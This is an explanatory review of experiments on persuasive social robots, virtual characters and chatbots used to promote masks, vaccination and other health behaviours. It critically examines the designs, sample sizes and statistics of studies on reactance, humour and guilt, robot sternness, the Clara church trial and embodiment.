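Persuading people is a different task from explaining. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, distracting people should reduce the difference in how persuasive they find strong and weak arguments.

In *Testing the Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Langholf, Battefeld and colleagues (2021) showed 83 people a video of a robot persuading people to wear a mask. According to Bielefeld University's *Completed projects*, it was a student project and the robot was Pepper. Each participant judged both a strong and a weak argument. Some also had to count how often they heard the word "mask", as a distraction.

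Viewers found the strong argument significantly more persuasive, and the distraction had no effect. The abstract does not include the size of the difference.

The result appears to go against the model, but the distraction may have been too weak. To count the word "mask", people have to listen to what the robot says about masks, whereas someone hurrying through a door with a phone in one hand is distracted in a different way. The groups were also small. If about 41 people were distracted and 42 were not, a study of this kind would reliably detect only an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and a change in the gap between two arguments can be even harder to detect.

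People who hear both a good argument and a bad one would be expected to rate the good one higher, but a passer-by hears only one and has no reason to rate it. People can also recognise a good reason for wearing a mask without needing it to persuade them, which would fit the finding that adding reasons to hand-sanitizer signs made no significant difference. A strong argument should matter more to someone who doubts that masks work, but Langholf and colleagues measured how persuasive the robot seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind.

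### Why pressure can backfire

Psychological reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away a choice. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. A woman who hears "You must wear a mask" may refuse because of the "must", even though she would have worn one unprompted. Reactance should be stronger when the pressure is greater and people care more about the freedom at stake.

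Counting how many people comply can hide this effect. Suppose 100 people pass a polite robot and 60 of them put on a mask. A sterner robot persuades 15 of the other 40, but 12 of the original 60 now refuse. The total rises to 63, so the sterner robot looks slightly more effective even though it put 12 people off wearing a mask. Researchers therefore also ask people whether a message threatened their freedom or felt manipulative.

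### Humour and guilt

A joke might reduce reactance because it does not sound like an order, while trying to make people feel guilty might increase it. Kharub, Lwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 206 students at a university in Sydney. The experiment ran from November 2019 to February 2020 and was about energy drinks, not COVID-19.

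Each student imagined standing at a vending machine and chose between two invented drinks, one high in caffeine and the other high in sugar. Nao, controlled by a researcher, then gave a humorous, guilt-inducing or plain factual message and suggested switching to the other drink. The students rated the message on seven-point scales and could change their choice.

| | Humour | Guilt | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
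| How fair the robot's persuasion seemed | 5.05 | 4.67 | 0.034 |
| Intention to buy | 4.48 | 3.72 | 0.006 |

The students thought the guilt message was more manipulative, as reactance theory would predict. The effects were modest, as the published test statistics imply that the type of message explained about 3.5% of the variation in perceived fairness and 4.6% in intention to buy. Humour did not do significantly better than the plain message, so the experiment supports avoiding guilt more strongly than it supports using humour.

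The students' choices did not follow their ratings. About a quarter of those who heard the guilt message switched drinks, the highest share of the three groups, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.576). The abstract nevertheless describes guilt as more likely to change people's choice. Intention to buy is also an odd measure of success for a message about the harm energy drinks can do, because a student who decided to avoid both drinks would score low.

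The guilt message may not have produced much guilt, since it scored only 4.06 out of 7 for guilt in a pilot test with 35 students. One version warned that a lot of sugar can lead to type 2 diabetes and weight gain, then offered the other drink, which is close to a plain health warning. Nao could act out the joke by giggling and putting its hands over its mouth, but it has a fixed face and few ways to express disappointment. Kharub and colleagues think this made the guilt message less effective. A robot with a more expressive face might get a different result with the same words.

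The students also had to write a course report on whether the message was effective and which kind of appeal it used. This gave them a reason to analyse the robot's technique that most people at a vending machine would not have, and it may have made them quicker to notice manipulation.

### Polite, displeased or angry

Several experiments with ERICA tested how stern a robot should be. In *Advocating Attitudinal Change Through Android Robot's Intention-Based Expressive Behaviors*, Ajibo, Ishi and Ishiguro (2021) had the android use a polite, gentle, displeased or angry manner to urge people to follow WHO's COVID-19 guidelines. Participants generally preferred politeness, but the examiners of Ajibo's doctoral thesis, *Studies on Negative Expressions by Social Robots* (2021), report that about half of the participants thought the negative manner was more appropriate or effective for changing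 behaviour. People who attached more importance to following rules rated it more highly.

Follow-up work that appeared in 2025 made a stronger case for anger. In an online experiment, 98 people living in the United States watched videos of ERICA dealing with someone who was breaking a rule or ignoring advice. The robot first made a polite request. Viewers then rated four ways it could continue: politely, with logical reasons, with displeasure or with anger. Their preferences depended on the situation:

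| Situation | Who might be harmed | What viewers favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring advice about diet | Mainly the person | No clear preference |
| Smoking where it is prohibited | Other people too | Displeasure |
| Breaking COVID-19 guidelines | Other people too | Anger |

The researchers report that the sterner manner was effective (p < 0.01), but only in the sense that viewers expected it to work. The robot in the videos was responding to somebody who had already ignored a polite request, which may explain why the results differ from the earlier preference for politeness. The results therefore don't support having a robot at a door start out angry.

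These viewers were also watching the robot tell off someone else. Reactance happens in the person being told off, but a bystander may enjoy seeing a rule-breaker scolded, especially when the rule protects the bystander. The questionnaire did ask viewers whether they would comply themselves, but it is easy to say yes when nobody is angry with you.

The stern robot appealed more to people who valued rules and to people who scored low on agreeableness, a personality trait linked to courtesy and concern for others. The researchers treated these as nearly the same group and left out the separate figures for people who valued rules. But the correlation between the two traits was only −0.41, so each accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. Many people who value rules must also be agreeable, and the results give little indication of how they would like a robot to behave.

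Another 100 people compared ERICA with CommU, the small robot from the hand-sanitizer experiment in Osaka. Both robots used the same words and similar gestures. Viewers rated politeness higher from CommU and logical reasons higher from ERICA. They also said they would be more likely to obey ERICA when it was authoritative and CommU when it was merely displeased. The researchers suggest that a stern manner suits a robot with a more human appearance and size. The comparison covered only diet and smoking, so it did not test which robot should give COVID-19 advice.

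### Appeals to a relationship with the robot

People sometimes look after their health for someone else's sake. A partner may say "I worry about you" instead of listing the risks of a bad habit. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology studied whether a robot can make this kind of appeal about sitting for too long. Among other things, they compared relationship-focused appeals, which stress what a person's behaviour means for their relationship with the robot, with target-focused appeals, which stress the consequences for health.

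In the online study *Affective and Cognitive Reactions to Robot-Initiated Social Control of Health Behaviors* (2024), people who watched videos of a robot found relationship-focused appeals less appropriate and less enjoyable. They also felt that these appeals threatened their freedom more, and they were less inclined to do what the robot asked. Reactance theory predicts this pattern. Positive strategies did better than negative ones on the same measures.

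A later laboratory experiment had a different result. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), 135 people met a real robot, played a game with it and then heard it urge them to get up and move. Those who heard an appeal focused on their relationship with the robot stayed active for 207 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for those who heard one about their health. An effect of this size is usually considered small (r = 0.21, where 0 means no difference). The two appeals did not differ in whether they got people to stand up or in how much people felt their freedom was threatened.

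The game may explain this, because an appeal to a relationship probably sounds stranger from a robot in a video than from one the person has just played with. People may also be bad at predicting how they will react. Someone may dislike the idea of a robot using their feelings to influence them, yet still walk around for an extra 43 seconds when it does. Whether a machine should influence people this way is a separate, ethical question.

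About half of the participants returned for a second session. Their relationship with the robot did not grow stronger, and fewer people did what it asked, possibly because of the novelty effect. People who felt more attached to the robot responded more to the health appeal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relationship-focused appeals work through attachment.

For COVID-19, the lack of a difference in standing up matters more than the difference in time, because a person either puts on a mask at the door or does not. The robot also has only a few seconds to ask, which leaves no time for a game first. An appeal to a relationship seems better suited to a care home, where residents see the same robot every day and have to keep a mask on for longer.

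### Should a robot act as an authority?

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, asked people to do difficult attention and memory tasks and then had a robot suggest a different answer. People were more willing to change their answers when the robot acted as a peer than when it acted as an authority. The robot was also more persuasive when it offered money than when it threatened a financial penalty. The researchers suggest that people may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy.

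Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the test used the robot Pepper and 32 participants aged 18 to 41. Half of them met Pepper as the experimenter, and the other half met it as an assistant to a human experimenter. With 16 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. Studies this small often overestimate the size of the significant effects they find.

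The task was also very different from checking masks. People taking a memory test have to judge whether the robot's answer is correct, and a robot that claims to be in charge is no more likely to be right. A robot checking masks at an entrance only has to show that it represents whoever made the rule, and the one at Ben-Gurion University may have done so with or without its flashing lights.

Other experiments on authority have had mixed results, according to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025). In one study, people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. In another, people doing a tedious computer task protested more when a robot was in charge than when a human was.

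### Is there a general rule?

Politeness is a reasonable starting point for a robot's manner, but it does not help in every situation. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) reviews research in which people found polite robots friendlier, less intrusive and more trustworthy. Politeness had a less consistent effect on what people did. In one study, patients were generally more likely to follow healthcare advice when a robot combined direct speech with polite gestures. In other studies, politeness gave no advantage when a robot encouraged people through boring or physically demanding tasks.

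Combining direct speech with polite gestures separates firmness from rudeness. "Please put your mask over your nose" is both clear and polite. Many comparisons of "firm" and "gentle" robots change the words, voice and body language together, so they cannot show which of these provokes resistance.

Another option is to match the robot's tone to the seriousness of the request. An older experiment cited in the school-shooter study found that people complied more when the tone matched. This fits the ERICA results, in which viewers accepted more sternness when other people were at risk. It would also mean that jokes about energy drinks are a poor guide to jokes about a deadly disease. But the school-shooter study also cites two studies in which playful and factual tones were equally persuasive.

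None of the experiments on humour, anger, authority or relationships measured whether people chose to wear a mask or keep their distance. Those on COVID-19 messages measured opinions, and the ones that recorded decisions or movement were about drinks, memory tests and sitting. A designer could reasonably start with a short, polite request and avoid making people feel guilty, since this would do little harm even if it were a mistake. There is much less support for making a robot angry.

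Generative robots will make it harder to tell which wording works, because every listener may hear different sentences. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) describes a small pilot in which such a robot tried to change how people shared out resources and succeeded in 22 of 36 attempts (61%). Only two participants said afterwards that it was not persuasive at all, and the researchers suspect a gap between how persuasive the robot seemed and how much it changed people's decisions.

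## Virtual characters that give advice in conversation

A robot at a door has a few seconds with each person, which is long enough to ask them to wear a mask but not to help someone who has doubts about a vaccine. A virtual character on a phone lets that person explain their doubts, ask questions and come back to the subject a week later. A research group at Northeastern University in Boston built one called Clara and planned a large trial of it with members of Black churches. The group has published much about how Clara works, but apparently no results on whether it led anyone to get vaccinated.

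### How a character produces a turn

*Virtual Agent-Based Communication Skills Training to Facilitate Health Persuasion Among Peers* (Nouraei, Rebello and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind one version of Clara. The script is a set of small flow charts nested inside larger ones. Each chart has a goal, such as finding out what worries the user. Each box is something Clara says, and the user's answer determines which box comes next.

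An invented example shows the steps, using the approach to hesitancy from *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (Steenstra, Patkar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later character from the same group. A user named Ruth has agreed to talk about the COVID-19 vaccine, and the character has asked what concerns her most.

1. Ruth's screen shows four possible answers, and she taps "They made it too fast". The software receives a code for that choice, so it has nothing to interpret. A character that accepts speech has to turn the sound into words and then work out what they mean, and it can go wrong at either stage.
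2. The software stores "concern: speed" in a database, next to Ruth's name and her earlier answer that she is undecided.
3. It moves to the next box. For an undecided user with this concern, the script acknowledges the worry and asks permission to give information.
4. It fills in a template with Ruth's name: "I can see why that would worry you, Ruth. Would you like to hear how researchers tested it?"
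5. A speech synthesizer produces the voice. A program called BEAT analyses the sentence and adds gestures, shifts of posture and facial expressions, timed to the words. It might raise the character's eyebrows on "tested", because that word introduces something new.
6. The screen shows the next menu, perhaps "Yes, tell me" and "Not now".

Asking permission is a technique from motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are undecided. The counsellor asks open questions, repeats what the person says and avoids arguing, which should also reduce reactance. Later the character might ask Ruth to rate her readiness from 1 to 10 and to give her own reasons for getting the vaccine.

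The database lets the character bring up Ruth's concern again next week, which may make it seem attentive. But it stores only "concern: speed". If Ruth's real worry is a cousin who fell ill after a vaccination, and speed was just the closest option on the list, the character will keep answering the wrong concern.

### Menus or open conversation

Nouraei and colleagues chose menus so that they could check every reply for correctness and safety, but menus limit users to the concerns the developers thought of. This is awkward for motivational interviewing, which relies on open questions. Even "What do you think about the vaccine?" becomes a multiple-choice question when the user has to pick from four answers.

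A menu can also steer people. Counsellors want people to voice their own reasons for changing, and a designer can guarantee this by offering only replies that give such reasons. Timothy Bickmore, who leads the work on Clara, lists in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) a 2019 paper from the group called "Coerced change-talk with conversational agents promotes confidence in behavior change". Someone who taps "I want to protect my grandchildren" because the other answers fit worse may not have been persuaded of anything.

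Open conversation avoids these problems, but the agent can misinterpret what people say. *A Mobile Application-Based Relational Agent as a Health Professional for COVID-19 Patients* (Chaudhry and Islam, 2022) mentions Akira, an agent that handled seven types of pandemic-related conversation with 90.6% accuracy. At that rate, if errors were independent, someone who asked five questions would have a 39% chance of getting at least one wrong response.

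Some systems accept free text but limit their replies. Chaudhry and Islam describe one that invited people to write about the pandemic, picked out a topic such as family or an emotion such as anxiety, and replied with a prompt for reflection. Such a prompt may still be useful if it slightly misjudges what the person wrote, but a factual answer about side effects is not useful if the system has misunderstood the question. Unlike the scripted Florence, WHO's later character S.A.R.A.H. uses a language model to compose its answers.

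Chaudhry and Islam showed sample conversations between an agent and a COVID-19 patient to 43 health professionals. The professionals' comments suggested that such an agent should follow clinical protocols, build trust and respond to patients' emotional needs. A script makes it easier for the agent to follow protocols but harder to do the other two.

A language model can also help write a script in advance. Steenstra's team did this for a game about vaccination, and clinicians checked the generated material for medical accuracy. This keeps the safety of a fixed script, but it doesn't help a user whose question isn't on the menu.

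### Clara's first pilots

Clara began as an adviser on diet, exercise and stress. Northeastern University's *This virtual nurse can tell you a prayer* describes the character as wearing a magenta blouse and striped head scarf, with a small cross on the office wall behind it. Bickmore said the community asked whether the team could help promote COVID-19 vaccines. David Wright, who heads the Black Ministerial Alliance of Greater Boston, linked distrust of the vaccines to the health system's documented mistreatment of African Americans over generations.

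Church members had helped to write Clara's lines. In *Community-Based Cultural Tailoring of Virtual Agents* (2020), they designed characters and rewrote a health conversation to include religious references. The researchers then tested characters that used the resulting principles to promote two health behaviours. Participants responded very positively.

*Community Dynamics in Technospiritual Interventions* (O'Leary, Parmar and colleagues, 2022) reports a four-week pilot in which 25 members of two predominantly Black churches used an app with a virtual character named Clara. Clara's menus offered both secular and spiritual answers, such as "It honors God's temple, my body" as a reason for healthy habits. The app also had a wall where members could post prayer requests. In interviews, 17 of the users talked about wanting closeness, opportunities for fellowship and privacy. These findings are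 useful for designing a church app, but the pilot did not cover vaccines, and without a comparison group it could not show whether Clara changed anyone's diet or exercise.

Publicity about the vaccine project blurred this difference. The Northeastern article quotes Bickmore as saying that the program "seems to be working, and most people like it", but it also says that the vaccine version had yet to launch, so the people who liked Clara had been talking to it about other things. In July 2021, Georgia Tech's *Virtual Counselor to Help Address Vaccination Hesitancy in Black Communities* repeated the quotation as a sign that the vaccine project was off to a good start.

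### The Northeastern trial

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $2.4 million for a four-year project to develop and test the vaccine version. The trial, registered as NCT04884750, was to include 600 adults from 12 churches. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Conversational Agent Vaccine Promotion RCT*, a copy of the registry entry, explains that software would assign each person at random to one of four versions when they first opened the app. All four had the character, and they differed in two ways:

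- **Engagement.** The high-engagement versions had reminder notifications and dialogue meant to build trust.
- **Tailoring.** Clara's advice about vaccination used either religious or secular language.

At 6 and 12 months, a research assistant would ask participants by video call whether they were up to date with COVID-19 and influenza vaccinations under Boston's guidelines. The answers are self-reported, and people who have spent a year with an app that promotes vaccination may be reluctant to admit that they are not up to date.

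A two-by-two design can answer two questions with the same participants. Here is an invented set of results, showing the share of people up to date after 12 months:

| | Secular language | Religious language |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | 20% | 24% |
| High engagement | 26% | 30% |

The high-engagement versions average 28%, six percentage points more than the low-engagement versions' 22%. The two versions with religious language average 27%, four points more than the secular versions' 23%.

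The table cannot show whether Clara increased vaccination. All four versions worked if only 10% of similar people would have become up to date without the app, but if 30% would have, the best version had no effect and the others may have discouraged vaccination. Comparing each person's status before and after would not settle this, because many people get an influenza vaccine every autumn anyway. The trial needed a fifth group with no character, or with a leaflet containing the same information.

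Even the engagement comparison combines two things, notifications and trust-building conversation. Steenstra and colleagues cite evidence that simple reminders, such as text messages, raise vaccination rates by a median of 6 to 12 percentage points, so if the high-engagement versions did better, the notifications alone might explain it. The tailoring comparison is cleaner, but the registry records only a difference in language. If the secular Clara also sat in front of a cross, the trial would test the effect of religious language but not of a religious-looking character.

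The trial was also too small to detect modest differences. With about a quarter of people vaccinated and 300 people in each group compared, it could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, but not the six or four in the example. It could reliably show that religious language worked better with high engagement than with low only if the effect of the language differed by about 20 points between the two.

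Participants might also have discussed the app with each other. The team invited everyone at the 12 churches to use it, and in the earlier pilot almost all the participants knew one another. A woman with the secular version could easily hear about the scripture in a friend's version, which would tend to make the versions look more alike.

### What happened to the trial?

Syfrah (2021), another copy of the registry entry, shows that the first participant enrolled on 12 December 2022. By then, well over a year after the first announcements, many people were deciding whether to have a booster rather than a first dose. Georgia Tech had said in 2021 that the team was deliberately recruiting people who had not had the COVID-19 vaccine. The registered criteria are broader and admit anyone behind on either COVID-19 or influenza vaccination, so a person who had missed only a flu shot could join.

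The study's planned completion date was 1 December 2025. The registry copies contain no results, and nobody had updated the entry since December 2023. Syfrah lists the status as "unknown", the official registry's label for a study that has passed its completion date and whose status nobody has confirmed for two years. ClinicalTrials.Veeva still lists the study as "enrolling".

Tufts Medicine, a partner institution, says on its *Completed Studies* page that the team evaluated the app in a trial "involving 600 congregants". This is exactly the planned number, and the page gives no results. Tufts Medicine also says that funding ended in January 2023, a month after the first person enrolled. The page is therefore weak evidence that 600 people took part, and even weaker evidence that they finished the trial.

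Funding for Bickmore's study of a conversational agent to promote COVID-19 vaccination may have ended before the study was finished. Pandemic PACT's database of research grants lists the grant, *Community-based Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent to Promote SARS-COV2 Vaccination*, with an end year of 2026 and no publications. NIH's record of the same grant gives an end date of 1 April 2025, before the last planned follow-up. NIH's record of another Bickmore grant, *Conversational Agents to Improve HPV Vaccine Acceptance in Primary Care*, gives the same end date, and NIH is known to have terminated that grant.

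FABBS's *NIH Cancels Grants Related to Vaccine Hesitancy and Uptake* (2025) reports that NIH was cancelling such grants in March 2025. The matching dates suggest that the church trial's grant was cancelled too, but NIH's record gives no reason, and a four-year grant that began in April 2021 was due to end at about that time anyway.

### Training people to persuade their friends

The group also tried using Clara to train vaccinated people to talk to others. In a study by Nouraei and colleagues, Clara taught 36 volunteers motivational interviewing. A second character, Mary, played an acquaintance who was hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine. At each turn, the trainee had at most two replies to choose from, one of which followed the method. If the trainee picked the other, for example by arguing, Mary became defensive and made an excuse to leave, and Clara offered another try.

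The researchers randomly assigned 12 people to lessons from Clara alone, 12 to lessons and practice with Mary, and 12 to a video of someone else using the system. Each trainee then talked for up to 15 minutes with an actor playing a hesitant woman. People who practised with Mary were more satisfied than those who watched the video. The actors' ratings of the trainees did not differ significantly between the groups, but groups of 12 are too small to rule out a worthwhile difference.

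Nouraei and colleagues conclude that all three versions of the training produced adequate counsellors. That may well be true, but the study had no untrained group and did not test anyone's counselling before the training, so it cannot show how much the trainees learned. The trainees also tried to persuade only actors, so the study cannot show whether their counselling leads people to get vaccinated.

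### ERICA and COVID-19 screening

A character can also ask the questions, as in screening for COVID-19. Chaudhry and Islam summarise an experiment in which Ishii and colleagues compared ERICA with a graphical web interface. ERICA, the android from the experiments on anger, is a robot rather than an on-screen character. In this study it was meant to show empathy and help people in self-quarantine feel less isolated.

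Ishii and colleagues found that ERICA's nonverbal behaviour improved the experience of the screening session and that users felt the android listened to and empathised with them. Chaudhry and Islam give no figures for the size of the difference. Comparing an android with a web page is also a weak test of what the nonverbal behaviour added, because the two differ in much more than facial expressions and gestures.

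Feeling heard is valuable to someone alone in quarantine, but a useful trial of ERICA for screening would check whether people reported their symptoms to it more accurately and whether those who needed a test or medical care got it. People might be more open with ERICA. Chaudhry and Islam cite research in which military personnel were more willing to disclose symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on a paper form. But people may have less reason to hide a cough, unless reporting it means staying home from work.

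### A better trial that ended early

The group's next project was about human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. The vaccine works best before exposure to the virus, so doctors offer it to children and young adolescents, and parents are closely involved in the decision. Steenstra and colleagues designed an app for both parents and children. Parents talked to an animated doctor, again through menus, and children could choose between a doctor and a fantasy game in which forest creatures posed riddles about HPV. Families could also choose questions for the app to send to the clinic before their appointment, which might help a child who is too shy to ask.

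This trial had the comparison the church trial lacked. The researchers planned to randomly assign 875 parent-child pairs to no app, an app for the parent only, or an app for both. The main outcome was whether the child received the vaccine within 16 months. Five months after recruitment began, NIH ended the grant, saying it did not prioritise research into vaccine hesitancy or ways to increase interest in vaccines. Only 21 pairs had completed the surveys before and after their clinic visit.

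| Average change | No app (4 pairs) | Parent only (9 pairs) | Parent and child (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's intention to vaccinate (five-point scale) | 0.00 | +0.44 | +1.00 |
| Child's intention (five-point scale) | +0.25 | +0.33 | +1.25 |
| Parent's knowledge (10 questions) | +0.75 | +3.00 | +2.25 |
| Parent's attitude (five-point scales) | −0.29 | +0.10 | −0.43 |

Intention rose more when both parent and child had the app, which Steenstra and colleagues interpret as a sign of a "dyadic advantage". However, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and the group without the app had only four families. The one-point difference in parents' intention between the first and last groups has a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +3, so the effect could be anything from harmful to very beneficial. All the families also saw a doctor between the two surveys,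 and the four without the app are too few to determine how much of the change was due to that visit.

Parents found the app very easy to use, rating it 6.8 out of 7, but their trust in the character averaged 3.9, almost exactly neutral. They tended to agree that the character had changed their attitude to HPV vaccination. Yet surveys before and after show little change in their attitudes, and a slight fall where both parent and child had the app, so people may not be good judges of whether a character has changed their minds.

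Steenstra and colleagues also cite a review of 25 childhood vaccination apps that found "little evidence" of increased uptake, even when users liked them. They hope to run the full trial and say it should use medical records to check whether participants were vaccinated.

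## Whether a face or body adds to the words

A robot that reminds people to clean their hands combines a message with a voice, movement and a face. The pandemic experiments suggest that this combination can change what people do, but they do not show how much of the change comes from the body or the face, which are the expensive parts. Older research offers some evidence that people comply more with a robot that is physically present. However, plain text has also shifted people's intentions, and in a large 2025 trial a page of government information did at least as well as a chatbot.

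### The missing comparison

To separate these ingredients, researchers would need to deliver the same message in the same place through a robot, a virtual character, a text chatbot, a poster and a person. Each pairing would isolate something different:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Robot in the room, or the same robot on live video | The effect of physical presence |
| Robot on video, or an animated character on the same screen | The effect of the kind of body |
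| Virtual character, or the same voice with no face | The effect of a face |
| Text chatbot, or a poster with the same information | The effect of being able to ask questions |
| Any of these, or a person | How a machine compares with a human |
| Any of these, or nothing | The effect of everything together |

Most pandemic studies belong in the last row, including the Osaka hand-sanitizer experiment. The Northeastern trial could not isolate the effect of a face either, because Clara appeared in every version.

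Suppose that 15% of people use a dispenser with nothing beside it, 31% use one with a moving sign, and 36% use one with a robot. A study that compares the robot with nothing would find a rise of 21 points, but a moving sign would produce 16 of those points without a robot. Comparing the robot with the sign is better, but it requires many more people. A study needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 36%. It needs about 1,400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 31% and 36%, and more if people on the same day behave alike.

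Such comparisons are rare for health robots in general. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, the January 2026 review, covers 39 studies. Nineteen compared different robot designs, and eight had no comparison group. Only four compared a robot with another way of delivering help, one each with a person, a virtual agent, a text display and a video. All four were about exercise, where a body is useful because the robot can demonstrate movements. The review's title search covered exercise, diet, smoking, alcohol and medication, but not masks or hand washing, so it may have missed some studies of COVID-19 precautions.

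### The case for a body

There are good reasons to expect a body to help. A robot in someone's path is harder to ignore than a web page, and it can look at the person, move closer and point to the dispenser. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, argue that these extra ways of communicating can make an interaction more engaging. They also warn that a body raises expectations. For example, people are more likely to expect conversation from a robot with a moving mouth, so they could be disappointed if it only plays recorded phrases.

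Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 experiments from 2003 to 2017 on the effect of a robot's body. The results all favoured the physical robot in 41 experiments (63%) and went against it in only four. On task performance, which includes whether people did what the agent asked, 37 experiments favoured the robot, 12 found no difference and three favoured the alternative. These add up to 52, not the 57 given in the review, and 52 matches the review's figure of 71% in favour of the robot.

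A tally like this does not show how large the differences were, and it gives a study of 20 people the same weight as one of 200. It also includes only published studies, and researchers who find that their robot does no better than a screen may be less likely to publish.

*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011) describes one of these experiments, in which participants moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. But according to Deng and colleagues, people were more willing to follow its odd request to throw books in the trash if it was physically there.

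For most people, a request to clean their hands is ordinary, and people cooperated with ordinary requests even when the robot was on a screen. A robot's physical presence might matter more for people who think masks are pointless, because a request to wear one may seem as odd to them as a request to throw away a book.

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments to find out where a robot's advantage comes from. The experiments covered robots in the room, robots on a screen, which have a body but aren't physically present, and virtual characters on a screen. Robots in the room were more persuasive than either kind of agent on a screen, and people viewed them more positively. People responded in much the same way to robots and virtual characters when both were on a screen. Li concludes that people respond to a robot's physical presence rather than to its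 body.

If Li is right, a health agency that can reach people only through their phones has little to gain from filming a robot. Li's conclusion is also a reason to be cautious about the video experiments with ERICA. But Li did not compare virtual characters with plain text, only with robots, so the survey does not show whether a face on a screen is worth adding. Like Deng and colleagues, Li looked at the direction of the effects and did not calculate their average size.

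The 2026 review repeats the claim that people comply more with physically embodied robots, but it contains no new experiment. It bases the claim on Li's survey and two papers from 2007 and 2012. The review did not assess how well the robots in its 39 studies worked. It also warns that short studies make it hard to tell persuasion from the effect of novelty, and in at least 25 of the 39, people met the robot only once.

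### Doubts from pooled results

Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, pooled the sizes of the effects instead of counting their directions. They compared robots in the room with versions on a screen or in virtual reality and found no significant difference in how humanlike or socially present the robots seemed, or in how engaged people were. This contradicts the earlier reviews, and the researchers conclude that non-physical versions are viable alternatives for research.

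The figures are too uncertain to show that the two are equivalent. Each main analysis used only 9 to 11 studies, and the studies' results varied widely. For engagement, the average correlation was −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.04. A correlation of −0.41 corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, so a large effect remains possible.

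Compliance was not one of the three outcomes, either. Esterwood and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's ratings. Whether someone puts on a mask is an objective measure, so that result somewhat supports the case for a body.

*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a preprint, pools 30 studies with 1,944 participants. It reports that physical presence had no significant effect on people's acceptance of robots, which includes trust and intention to use them. The average correlation was 0.07 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.16). This more precise estimate suggests that any overall effect on acceptance is small. Neither analysis refutes Li's finding about persuasion, because accepting a robot is different from complying with it.

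### What text can do without a face

Altay, Hacquin and colleagues built a text chatbot for people with doubts about COVID-19 vaccines. They reasoned that people who read a leaflet think of objections it cannot address. According to the Communication Initiative's *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact*, the chatbot offered six opening questions, such as "Are COVID-19 vaccines safe?", and the answers led to further questions, with 51 in all. Users could also select "Why should I trust you?" to learn who the researchers were and who had funded them.

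In late December 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 701 people in France either to use the chatbot for as long as they liked or to read 93 words about how vaccines work. Among the 338 people in the chatbot group, the share with a positive attitude to COVID-19 vaccines rose from 43% to 59%, and the share who said they did not want to be vaccinated fell from 36% to 29%. Afterwards, people in the chatbot group were more willing to get vaccinated than those who had read the short text.

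This is a substantial change for a few minutes of reading, but half of the chatbot users spent between 5 and 12 minutes with it, while the 93-word comparison text takes about half a minute to read. The trial therefore cannot separate the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of more information, and the researchers say they did not design it to. People who used the chatbot for longer changed their minds more, but they chose how long to stay, and those already open to persuasion may have read for longer.

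One to two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed significantly in their attitudes or intentions. The researchers think heavy news coverage of vaccination probably raised the control group to the chatbot group's level. The chatbot group could instead have slipped back before the news raised both groups, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which happened.

Other agents ask users to do most of the writing. *Expressive Interviewing Agents to Support Health-Related Behavior Change* (Stewart, Welch and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized study of COVID-19 behaviours that used an automated writing system. The system combined motivational interviewing with expressive writing, in which people write about a stressful experience. The researchers wanted to reach more people at a lower cost than human counselling, and to adapt the help quickly to events such as the pandemic.

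A face may not help much when people are asked to write about having broken the lockdown rules. Deng and colleagues suggest that agents without a body should be good enough when people have to reveal personal information. People may also prefer not to have a character watching while they write.

Cory COVID-Bot, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, had a cartoon of a friendly middle-aged librarian as its face. *Testing behaviour change with an artificial intelligence chatbot* (van Baal, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot with 59 people in Melbourne in October 2020. All three groups used the same chatbot with the same librarian, so the study does not test the effect of either the chatbot or the librarian. Two groups also saw a short animation without words, which showed COVID-19 separating a family in one group and cases growing exponentially in the other.

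The family animation increased how important people thought testing was, compared with the control group, but did not significantly change whether they said they would get tested. Only 25 of the 59 participants answered the question about getting tested. Those who had seen the animation about exponential growth gave higher answers than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). In their discussion, van Baal and colleagues nevertheless describe this group as "much more likely" to say they would get tested. The groups also used the chatbot one after another, on four days over an 11-day period, so news about the outbreak may have affected them differently.

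Participants as a whole became more certain about whether the lockdown rules allowed low-risk outings. Their average rose from 24.9 to 32.3 on a scale where 50 means complete certainty, but it barely changed for high-risk outings. Every participant had used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and participants could have become more certain of a wrong answer. The result for the family animation is the most relevant here, as tentative evidence that pictures can add something to a chatbot's words.

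### A chatbot against a page of text

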